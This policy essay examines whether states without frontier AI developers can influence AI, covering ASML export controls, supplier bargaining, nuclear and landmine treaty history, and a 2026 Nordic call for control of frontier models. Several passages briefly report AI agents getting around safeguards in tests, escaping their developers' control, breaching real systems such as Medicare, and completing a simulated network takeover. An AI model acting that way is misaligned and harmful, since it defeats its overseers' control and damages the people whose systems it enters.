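
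The Dutch got at least some time in return. Licences issued that September let ASML keep shipping the newly restricted machines until January 2024, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. When the US government learned how many machines were going to China, it protested, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences.

In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over somewhat older DUV machines bound for advanced chip production in China, if they contained any American parts. Eleven months later the Dutch required licences for the same machines, and the American rule stopped applying to them. In Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the minister explained that chips made on these machines could be crucial to advanced military equipment, without mentioning Washington. The Dutch had regained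 the right to decide on these exports by adopting the American restriction.

In April 2025, the Netherlands also began requiring export licences for some measuring and inspection tools, matching American rules from December 2024, as Tweakers' *Nederland breidt exportcontroles op productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders uit* reports. In November 2025, part of the Dutch list moved onto the EU's common list of sensitive goods, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). This barely changed what ASML could export, but the Netherlands can no longer drop those controls on its own.

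In 2026 the Dutch government began to refuse in public. In April, members of both parties in Congress had introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to China and restrict servicing of those that five Chinese companies already own. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its rules to their products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ASML expects China to account for about a fifth of its 2026 sales of €44–45 billion, so the bill could cost it up to €9 billion a year in sales.

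The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do," Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. He also complained that the United States was sending high-grade AI chips to China while restricting its allies' machines. Congress will probably vote on the bill in mid-December. Its members have tied it to the annual defence budget, which Sjoerdsma sees little chance of failing, according to Metronieuws' *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026).

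None of these restrictions concerned how frontier developers train or test their models. When Schreinemacher introduced licensing, she cited the risk that advanced chips would help other countries build modern weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), which contains her explanation, doesn't mention AI safety. The January 2023 deal is secret and could contain safety conditions, but nothing public suggests that the Dutch ever asked for any.

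The 2023 rule lets the minister attach conditions to a licence, mainly to make sure that a machine reaches its declared user and serves its declared purpose. For a condition about AI safety to reach the company that trains a model, ASML would have to impose it on TSMC, TSMC on Nvidia, and Nvidia on that company. Dutch customs officers could check whether a machine had arrived in Taiwan, but not whether a developer in California had tested a model properly.

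The controls have still affected who can build frontier AI. Chinese engineers now make advanced chips on DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and yields fewer working chips. IO+ reports that Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips this way. A Dutch frontier model would not have given the Netherlands comparable leverage over Chinese developers.

It is less clear whether slowing those developers reduces harm. Many of them publish their models' weights, so slower progress in China leaves criminals with weaker tools but also gives outside states worse models to fall back on if Washington cuts them off.

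### Asking for something in return

Some writers think the Netherlands and other suppliers could use this power for their own purposes. Ghori suggests in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that the Netherlands might bring about a new world order just by subtly signalling that it is willing to break with its allies on China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who are more measured, think chokepoints matter most where AI threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. Chatham House proposes that states trade specialised capabilities for long-term guarantees of access to advanced models.

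Forethought has the most ambitious plan. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and assumes the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China. At first, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European states would keep supplying chips and machinery in return for frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would sell to China instead. Later they would demand "kill switches" to disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal. Forethought does not advise them to develop their own frontier AI, because it thinks catching up would be too hard.

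This first stage would secure access without changing how anyone trains a model. In the second stage, suppliers would use their remaining power to demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush them.

Forethought admits that this is a lot to ask. The promise would hold only if the US government could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build another without the restriction, and other countries would have to verify this. No government seems likely to agree to these terms.

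The same plan contains more modest requests. Allies could ask to see the specifications that govern how AI used by the American government behaves, and ask that military AI obey international law. They could also ask for prompt notice when an AI agent escapes its developer's control, an arrangement Australia now has. Washington could grant these requests without giving up much. A supplier whose threat would also ruin its own best company is more likely to win a small concession than a large one.

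### Whether the threat would work

The Netherlands does not fully control ASML's machines. ASML builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. A subsidiary in San Diego makes their light source, and another in San Jose develops inspection tools. The US foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department control foreign goods made with American technology. One former American official told Dylan that this rule was a "pistol on the table" in the talks with the Dutch.

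Dylan asked why Washington hadn't used the rule sooner. The officials mostly said that President Biden valued alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. This is the best evidence against chokepoints as leverage, but former American officials have some reason to play down Dutch strength, and nobody in The Hague made a threat at the time. A stoppage would also hurt the United States more now that its companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. On the other hand, the restraint those officials describe under Biden may have ended with his presidency.

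Dylan sets three conditions for real leverage. The stronger country must be unable to replace what it would lose, it must lose more than the supplier does, and the supplier must be able to withstand any escalation that follows. ASML clearly meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, since a long stoppage would wreck ASML's business. The Dutch position looks weakest on the third, because the United States could escalate in finance or defence, where the Netherlands depends on it.

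China can retaliate too. IO+ reports that it adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. China could also further restrict exports of critical raw materials. ASML might be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. Forethought's alternative of selling to China would please Beijing, but China would have to offer AI good enough to replace American models, which the Netherlands has spent seven years helping to make harder.

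A threat would be stronger if the other suppliers joined it, but each has reasons not to. Taiwan could affect developers sooner than the Netherlands, because TSMC's chips need only packaging and installing. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it can hardly threaten to change sides. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea, a major source of memory chips, is aligning itself with Washington to build leverage. Japan's Nikon competes with ASML in immersion DUV machines and could take customers that ASML gave up. Washington would need to win over only one or two of these countries to weaken the rest.

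Using a chokepoint also encourages others to replace it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warns that tighter restrictions would have the same effect in China, though he has sales to protect. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' China committee, replies that Beijing will try to replace ASML anyway. Because EUV machines would take far longer to copy than a chemical, a first threat might work, but it would give every customer a reason to pay for an alternative.

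The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends that allied coalitions hold such leverage as a deterrent rather than use it routinely. That suits a power that is slow, costly and likely to weaken over time. But a deterrent works only if the other side considers it, and by Dylan's account the other side didn't consider the Dutch one. Omroep Brabant's *Na Tweede Kamer stuurt ook kabinet een brief over exportbeperkingen ASML* reports that when reporters asked the prime minister, Rob Jetten, whether he would use ASML to put pressure on Washington, he wouldn't say but ruled nothing out.

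### Is a supplier taking part?

People who believe a country must take part in AI development could accept all this and reply that the Netherlands does take part. Nobody could train today's frontier models without chips made with ASML's machines. On this view, Dutch influence over China supports their claim.

If supplying the industry counts as taking part, a great many countries take part. Germany supplies the mirrors and lasers, Taiwan the chips and South Korea the memory. The claim is then that a country needs something developers want. That is probably true, but access to the EU's customers would also qualify, and the claim is no longer an argument for a national model.

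The Dutch case might justify subsidizing a future ASML, but a government that did so now might wait decades for any leverage. The Dutch economics ministry helped set up ASML in 1984, and public money paid for about half of the company's research in the early years. Nobody could have known then that the investment would one day matter for AI.

Supplying machines also brings few of the advantages people expect from building models. ASML's engineers work inside chip factories and don't learn what a model can do, so the Dutch government knows no more about OpenAI's tests than the Norwegian government does. It can't order a developer to repair a fault either. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a possible future in which great powers give middle powers exclusive AI deals in return for resources and manufacturing capacity. A supplier with such a deal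 would be guaranteed access to AI but have little say in how the developer made it.

The bargaining argument is stronger. Jetten raised the MATCH Act with President Trump, and Sjoerdsma discussed it with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed the June order. Few countries of 18 million people have that kind of access to US leaders on AI chips. So far, Dutch ministers have used it to defend ASML's exports.

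## Nuclear weapons and landmines: what states achieved with and without the weapon

Britain's atomic bomb is the best historical case for building a dangerous technology to have a say over it. Britain held a formal veto over the American bomb during the Second World War but lost it soon afterwards. It then built its own bomb and regained much of the American cooperation it had lost. Ireland had no nuclear weapon and no prospect of one, yet its diplomats drafted the bargain at the centre of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

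### The veto Britain had before it had a bomb

Britain had a head start. In March 1940 two émigré physicists in Birmingham showed that a bomb would need far less uranium than experts had assumed. But by July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, thought the project too large and expensive for Britain. He advised Churchill to move the design work and its staff to the United States, according to the *Chronology* in a British Academy collection of cabinet papers.

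Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec on 19 August 1943 that neither Britain nor the United States would use the bomb against anyone else, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent. In return, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Britain let the American president decide what share it would get of any commercial benefits after the war.

British scientists later helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, so Britain was less of an outsider than Norway or Chile is in AI. But the factories and the bombs were American, and Britain did not test its own weapon for another nine years.

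Britain's veto made no visible difference to the one decision it covered, the bombing of Japan. Churchill initialled Britain's consent on 1 July 1945 and never took the question to his cabinet, according to the historian Peter Hennessy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. Hymans's *Britain and Hiroshima* says that Britain gave blanket consent, and so gave up any say over targets or the number of bombs.

In August 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any other country, including allies. Britain's veto over using the bomb survived on paper until January 1948. That month Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, told a congressional committee in a top-secret statement that new talks with Britain and Canada had removed "all embarrassing political provisions", including the veto. Britain also gave up most of its 3,200 tons of uranium, although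 its negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any. In return it got an exchange of information that Lovett called "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, 1948). Britain had by then been working on its own bomb for a year, but it still lost the veto and most of the uranium.

Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, flew to Washington in December 1950 to try to recover some say over the bomb's use, after a press conference left the impression that President Truman might use it against China. Truman promised not to use the bomb without consulting Britain but refused to put this in writing, saying that writing a promise down made a man's word no better. Ambassador Jessup, who took the note, kept the promise out of the official American account (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*). US officials then got the British to delete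 it from the copy of the British minutes that the two sides exchanged. The UK AI Security Institute's access to American models depends on similar goodwill.

### What Britain's own bomb bought

When ministers discussed a British bomb in October 1946, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, who ran economic policy, said the country could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. According to Sir Michael Perrin, an adviser who was in the room, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Perrin recalled the phrase on television in 1982, and Hennessy points out that it isn't in the minutes. Perrin also said that the American secretary of state had just talked down to Bevin, who didn't want any later foreign secretary to be treated the same way.

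Bevin was making the bargaining argument. Attlee and five ministers approved the bomb in January 1947, at a meeting that neither Dalton nor Cripps attended. *What's the Context?* (2022), by UK government historians, adds a reason that had little to do with prestige. No treaty obliged the United States to defend Britain, and NATO was still two years away.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb four weeks later. Britain's attempt at a hydrogen bomb in May 1957 produced less than a third of the intended explosive power. A test on 8 November reached the megaton range, but President Eisenhower had already agreed on 24 October to change the McMahon Act. That was three weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, so fear of Soviet technology probably influenced him at least as much as British success.

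Still, Britain's own weapons programme clearly mattered. Congress allowed the fullest exchange of weapons information only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, and only Britain qualified, according to an account quoted by Lowry (2018). Britain and the United States signed their agreement on 3 July 1958. Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, among others, got narrower agreements within a year. This is good evidence for the knowledge argument, because a state without a weapons programme could not have obtained the same secrets.

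The bomb did not end Britain's dependence on the United States, however. Britain cancelled its own rocket in 1960 and chose an American missile, Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962. Prime Minister Macmillan then had to ask President Kennedy for Polaris submarine missiles. Edward Heath, a minister at the time, said the affair had shown the public how much Britain depended on the United States, and the defence minister said the country couldn't afford a fallback of its own. A government that trained a national AI model on imported chips might depend on its supplier in a similar way.

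It is much less clear that the bomb gave Britain any say over how other countries used theirs. The chiefs of staff hoped it would. In June 1954 they warned Churchill that the United States might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union, and claimed that with a hydrogen bomb Britain could "be on terms with" both powers. *A matter of joint decision* is about the agreement Macmillan and Eisenhower reached four years later on how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain. But Britain probably got that agreement more because it hosted the bases than because it had the bomb. Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the State Department also discussed the use of atomic weapons with Canada in the early 1950s, although Canada had none.

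The bomb may have made Britain safer if it ever deterred an attack, but nobody can show that it did. For everyone else, the immediate effect was that a third country was now testing nuclear weapons.

### Britain and the test ban

The tests themselves were dangerous. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 of them in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from an American test reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of its crew. A much later US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the decade's tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths among Americans. These figures and the history of the negotiations come from *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

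Talks on a test ban opened in Geneva in October 1958 between the three countries that had tested nuclear weapons. Britain was included because it had the bomb. A seat was worth having because the talks nearly failed over how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory and had once asked for 20 visits a year. By early 1963 they were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering three.

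Macmillan worked hard to break this deadlock. In January 1963 he asked to join private talks that the Americans and Soviets had arranged, and Kennedy agreed, according to the US Department of State's *Editorial Note*. In March he sent Kennedy a 13-page letter about the nuclear talks. The two then wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and in June Macmillan told parliament that this correspondence had led to new talks in Moscow (Hansard, 1963).

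Britain had less influence once the talks began. Its negotiator, Lord Hailsham, admitted to the Americans that his instructions were to accept whatever terms they and the Soviets agreed for a ban that left out underground tests, according to the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. An American source might understate Britain's role, but a British diplomat, Duncan Wilson, also thought that the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, was the great man of the meeting, according to Barnett's *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*.

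The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Burr and Montford consider it a public-health success, but say it made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers keep developing weapons. France and China ignored the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, so having the weapon was not enough to make a state help reduce the danger. Britain's role also depended on what its government wanted.

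Some historians have argued that Britain could support arms control only after it had its hydrogen bomb and its agreement with Washington. *So sophisticated and so barbarous*, a paper based on records from Britain's weapons laboratory, disputes this and finds that Britain was always reluctant to test. Either way, if Macmillan's persistence brought the ban forward by even a year, it spared people a good deal of fallout, since the Americans and Soviets had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. This is the strongest argument for Britain's bomb as a means of reducing harm, though both superpowers had their own reasons to stop, including the fright of the Cuban missile crisis and a shared wish to isolate China.

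### Ireland's resolutions

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed a bargain at the United Nations in which states with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others and states without them would not make any. Most governments were then more worried about testing, so he attached the idea to an American-led resolution on a test moratorium, according to a commentary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. At first both promises were to be voluntary and to last only while testing was suspended.

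Aiken proposed a new text every year, and the General Assembly passed the first of these resolutions in 1959. In 1960 he recruited Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco as sponsors, and the resolution passed by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions (The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*). The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960) records that Australia and Belgium, both American allies, abstained, while Canada, another ally, voted in favour.

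The historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, in *Ireland*, finds that Aiken's main difficulty was persuading the United States and NATO, whose values Ireland shared. Washington wanted the freedom to keep nuclear weapons in allied countries. In August 1961 Aiken's ministry gave the American embassy in Dublin an early draft of its next resolution. The final text called on nuclear states to keep control of their weapons, which allowed the Americans to keep bombs in West Germany as long as American officers held them.

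Ireland was the sole sponsor this time. Its diplomats left out a proposal for a new disarmament committee, which might have caused delay, and had the assembly adopt the text by acclamation, which got around French objections. The resolution, which called for a treaty with inspections, passed unanimously on 4 December 1961. *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin* (Ronan, 1961), written the next day, shows how closely the Irish draft anticipated the treaty that followed.

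Seven years later, the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made Aiken's bargain binding, and Ireland's government says that he was invited to sign first in recognition of it (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*). Non-nuclear states gained a right to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to check. Kennedy feared in 1963 that the world might have 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but it has nine today. American pressure, American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb account for part of the difference.

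Non-nuclear states did not get disarmament. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members only to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards it, with no deadline. Inspections are compulsory for members without nuclear weapons but not for the five states the treaty recognises as having them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

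The treaty also depended heavily on American and Soviet interest. The Soviets feared a West German bomb, and the Americans worried about China and Israel. In August 1962 the US secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that both countries would be better off if no more states developed nuclear weapons. The two governments put forward a common draft in 1967, and without it there would have been no treaty worth having. They might well have agreed on a similar treaty without Ireland. But Aiken was proposing the bargain when the United States still opposed it, and by the time the superpowers wanted a treaty, every UN member had accepted its outline.

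Small countries can take some encouragement from this, but they have less to bargain with over AI. The superpowers needed non-nuclear states to sign because some of them, such as West Germany and Sweden, could have built a bomb, so their promise not to was worth concessions. Hardly any state without a frontier model could credibly threaten to train one, so most would get very little for promising not to.

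### Two treaties without the main powers

In the 1990s Canada led a campaign to ban anti-personnel mines, which go on killing farmers and children long after a war. The United States wanted an exemption for Korea and stayed out when the other negotiators refused. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join either.

The signatories could reduce the harm directly, because many had their own mines to destroy. The treaty had some effect on non-members too. Under Presidents Obama and Biden, the United States limited its use of mines largely to Korea, though the treaty did not bind it. But Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 the Trump administration removed the limits, according to the Russian regional site 72news. MAG (2026), a mine-clearing charity, notes that the treaty also became a model for the 2008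 convention on cluster munitions.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led Russia's neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave the Ottawa Convention. Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's two weeks later and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of the risk to civilians. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on buying and making mines (UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026)). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war. Canada and the UN reply that the treaty doesn't permit this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

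Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain that figure, since none took effect before the last week of the year, but they may increase casualties in later years. The great majority of members have stayed in the treaty, but it has failed where members faced a hostile neighbour that had never signed. Leaders who fear falling behind China in AI already use the same argument, that a country can't hold back while its rival doesn't, and it could also lead cautious states to leave a pact on AI.

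In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to make, keep, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. The treaty had less scope than the Ottawa treaty to change what its members did, because they had no nuclear weapons to give up and nearly all had already renounced them under the 1968 treaty. Supporters hope the ban will make nuclear weapons shameful, as the Ottawa treaty did to some extent for mines. That may happen over decades, but so far no state has dismantled a warhead because of the ban.

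### How far the comparison with AI holds

States that don't build frontier AI have leverage over its developers that they never had over nuclear powers. Frontier developers want foreign customers, so the EU or Malaysia can threaten to shut them out of their markets. Ireland had no purchases to withhold from the nuclear powers, because governments own nuclear weapons and don't sell them. A state can also regulate how its own employers and platforms use AI, whereas no domestic law would have protected Irish people from a nuclear war.

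The commercial use of AI also makes bans much harder. Giving up landmines weakens an army somewhat but takes nothing from civilians. A country that gave up frontier models would lose their help with medicine, software and cyber defence, so few governments would sign a treaty like the Ottawa treaty. They might agree to ban particular uses or particular dangerous abilities.

The analogy is also weak on verification. Nuclear diplomats could bargain over measured amounts of uranium. In 1958 scientists from both sides calculated that about 170 monitoring posts could detect an atmospheric test as small as one kiloton. Even so, the negotiators never agreed on how many underground explosions to inspect. Inspectors could count AI chips and measure the power a data centre draws, but they couldn't learn from either which tests a developer was running. Even OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach.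 Anyone who proposes an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency has to say what its inspectors would look at.

Non-proliferation is harder for AI because models can be copied. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear states promise not to hand over their weapons, and a recipient would still need to store and maintain them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no inspector could find all the copies. Non-proliferation could therefore apply at most to models that developers still keep on their own servers, and only if they prevent theft.

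Some of this history still applies to AI. The Quebec veto and Truman's promise both show that a builder can take away a partner's say once it no longer needs the partner, despite a signed agreement or a friendship. Outside states negotiating for early access to models should expect the same and ask for things that are hard to take back, such as test results they may keep and the chance for their staff to learn the methods. Aiken's success suggests that they should also settle on the text of an agreement before the United States and China want one.

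The 1963 test ban may be the most useful precedent because fallout, like the Medicare breach, harmed people abroad who had no part in the tests that caused it. The superpowers agreed to stop those tests but continued the ones they could contain underground, and the arms race went on. Developers could similarly accept a rule that keeps untested agents away from other people's systems while they continue racing to build better models. The rule would not prevent loss of control or misuse after release, but it would require little of the United States and China, which makes their agreement easier to imagine, though the test ban still came nine years after fallout hit the *Lucky Dragon*.

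## The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI: coordination among outside states

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland published a short statement calling for international control of the most advanced AI models. Leaders from 20 countries, none of which hosts a frontier developer, signed it at the outset. Four days later, the United States and China announced separate talks on AI risks. This is the best current evidence for the bargaining argument, which holds that states with frontier AI listen only to each other.

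### What the leaders asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were responding to concerns raised by people at AI companies, according to Anews. They also cited AI systems that had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real systems. Australia's Anthony Albanese signed the statement, which came out two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach.

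In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders address a different group with each of their demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
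- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

The demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, even though a company can't impose a legal duty on itself. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which can already compel the developers of the strongest models to test them, so the demand adds little to existing EU law. It would be a substantial change for Canada or Kenya, which have no such law.

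The leaders also want oversight that doesn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Poorer countries have reason to worry about a wider gap when richer ones call for control, and the promise probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign alongside Germany.

### Who signed

The first list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and one name is von der Leyen's. The countries include Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia, but also Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, and neither are Japan, South Korea and India.

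ERR News reported that more than 30 countries had joined by 5 November but did not name the new ones, so it is unclear whether France is among them. Britain apparently still had not joined when it signed a separate statement with Norway a week later.

The group has more power than its polite wording suggests. The first signatories make up roughly a quarter of the world economy, counting the whole EU market, which the Commission regulates. The Dutch government also licenses exports of ASML's machines. But the leaders did not offer to use this power. They set no deadline and named no consequence for a company or government that ignored them, which may be why such different governments could agree.

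### The proposed institution

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Setting standards looks like the easiest of the tasks the leaders list. A common standard could specify the computing power and tools used in a test and the result that counts as dangerous, so that Norway could rely on a test done in Singapore.

Verification means that someone other than the developer confirms that the tests took place and the reported results are right. The institution could employ its own inspectors or approve outside laboratories. In both cases, the inspectors would need access to the model before release, sometimes with its safeguards off, and at present only the American and British governments get that. To prevent another Medicare breach, the inspectors would also have to see what developers do in internal tests, which no outside government sees.

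The least familiar task is convening states when a model reaches an agreed level of ability. Suppose that level had been completing the British institute's simulated takeover of a company network, which an AI model first did in April 2026. Governments would have met that month, but only because Anthropic had chosen to give British testers access. The leaders don't propose giving such a meeting the power to stop a developer from training or releasing anything.

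Almost everything else is undecided. The leaders have not said what the thresholds would be, who would measure them, whether the institution would be a new agency or part of an existing one, or whether it could start without the United States and China. It could probably do some useful work without them, such as training testers and keeping a register of incidents. But it could verify only what developers chose to show it or were required to show by its members' laws.

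The International Atomic Energy Agency is a mildly encouraging example of an agency that started weak and gained powers later. It opened in 1957, but most states did not have to accept inspection of all their nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it from the beginning.

### What followed

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call the same day and repeated the call's proposal for an institution. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that he also invited experts from frontier developers to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which had just published its first brief. A secretary-general can't create the institution himself, so the proposal now depends on member states.

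Norway has promised to follow up on the call. It will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and will make the safety of frontier models its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Sweden and Lithuania, two of the group's eight member states, were not on the first list of signatories. Norway can use the year to work out details with close neighbours, but the eight countries alone have little influence over a Californian developer.

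Britain has a larger forum in the G20, which it will preside over in 2027. Chatham House notes that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed Britain in his UN speech to leading work on a global agreement. The G20 usefully includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a text. The G7, where Canada has been discussing a joint board to evaluate models, has the same problem because the United States is also a member.

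Developers responded most clearly at a meeting that Emmanuel Macron held in Paris and online on 9 November. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports that about 50 people took part, including heads of government, company leaders and researchers. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed a joint text committing them to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. A public directory is to hold the test results that aren't sensitive. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions.

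Macron's text covers much the same ground as the Nordic one, though he may have reached his positions independently. It shows that leading developers will make voluntary commitments to an outside state. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a reason to look cooperative that week, because the European Commission had just sent them a second round of questions about their agents' escapes. Nobody has yet shown that either text changed how a developer trains or tests a model.

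### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments were already talking when they announced their dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the first session took place during a round of trade negotiations. The call had come out three days earlier and is unlikely to have prompted the dialogue.

The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's State Council called it an AI dialogue but otherwise described much the same agreement. According to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel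 for AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side put this into a written statement after the talks. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether it went ahead.

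In Shenzhen Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Yet Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). He seems to object more to agreeing on rules with every country than to agreeing on rules at all. The bargaining argument predicts this preference, which hurts the prospects of Støre's institution.

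China's position is a little more open to involving other countries. A reporter asked its foreign ministry in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, and the spokesperson replied that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Beijing gives up little by saying this while Washington refuses. China could show that it is serious by signing the Nordic call, which remains open to new countries.

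It is less certain that the United States and China are talking because they host frontier developers. They also have the world's two largest economies and are military rivals, and their AI talks are part of a trade negotiation in which Trump wants China to buy more from American farmers. A frontier developer would not give Norway comparable economic or military power. No third country hosts a frontier developer, so nobody can observe whether a smaller country with one would have been invited.

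The US and China have not agreed on much. Neither has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The EU already has such a rule. Anthropic's public promise to notify Australia is more specific than what the US government has publicly promised China.

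Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He points out that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Hosting frontier developers may therefore get a government into the negotiations but also give it a strong reason to refuse any limit on those developers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

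### What outside states could do together

The most powerful step for the first signatories would be to agree on conditions for selling AI in their markets. Australia accounts for about 1.5% of the world economy, so a developer could leave its market without losing much. Leaving all the signatories' markets would cost far more. Each country could pass a law requiring any developer that sells to its citizens to report a breach to the affected government within, say, 72 hours, and to keep untested agents away from other people's systems. The law would cover a developer's internal tests as well as its products, but not a company that sells nothing in those countries.

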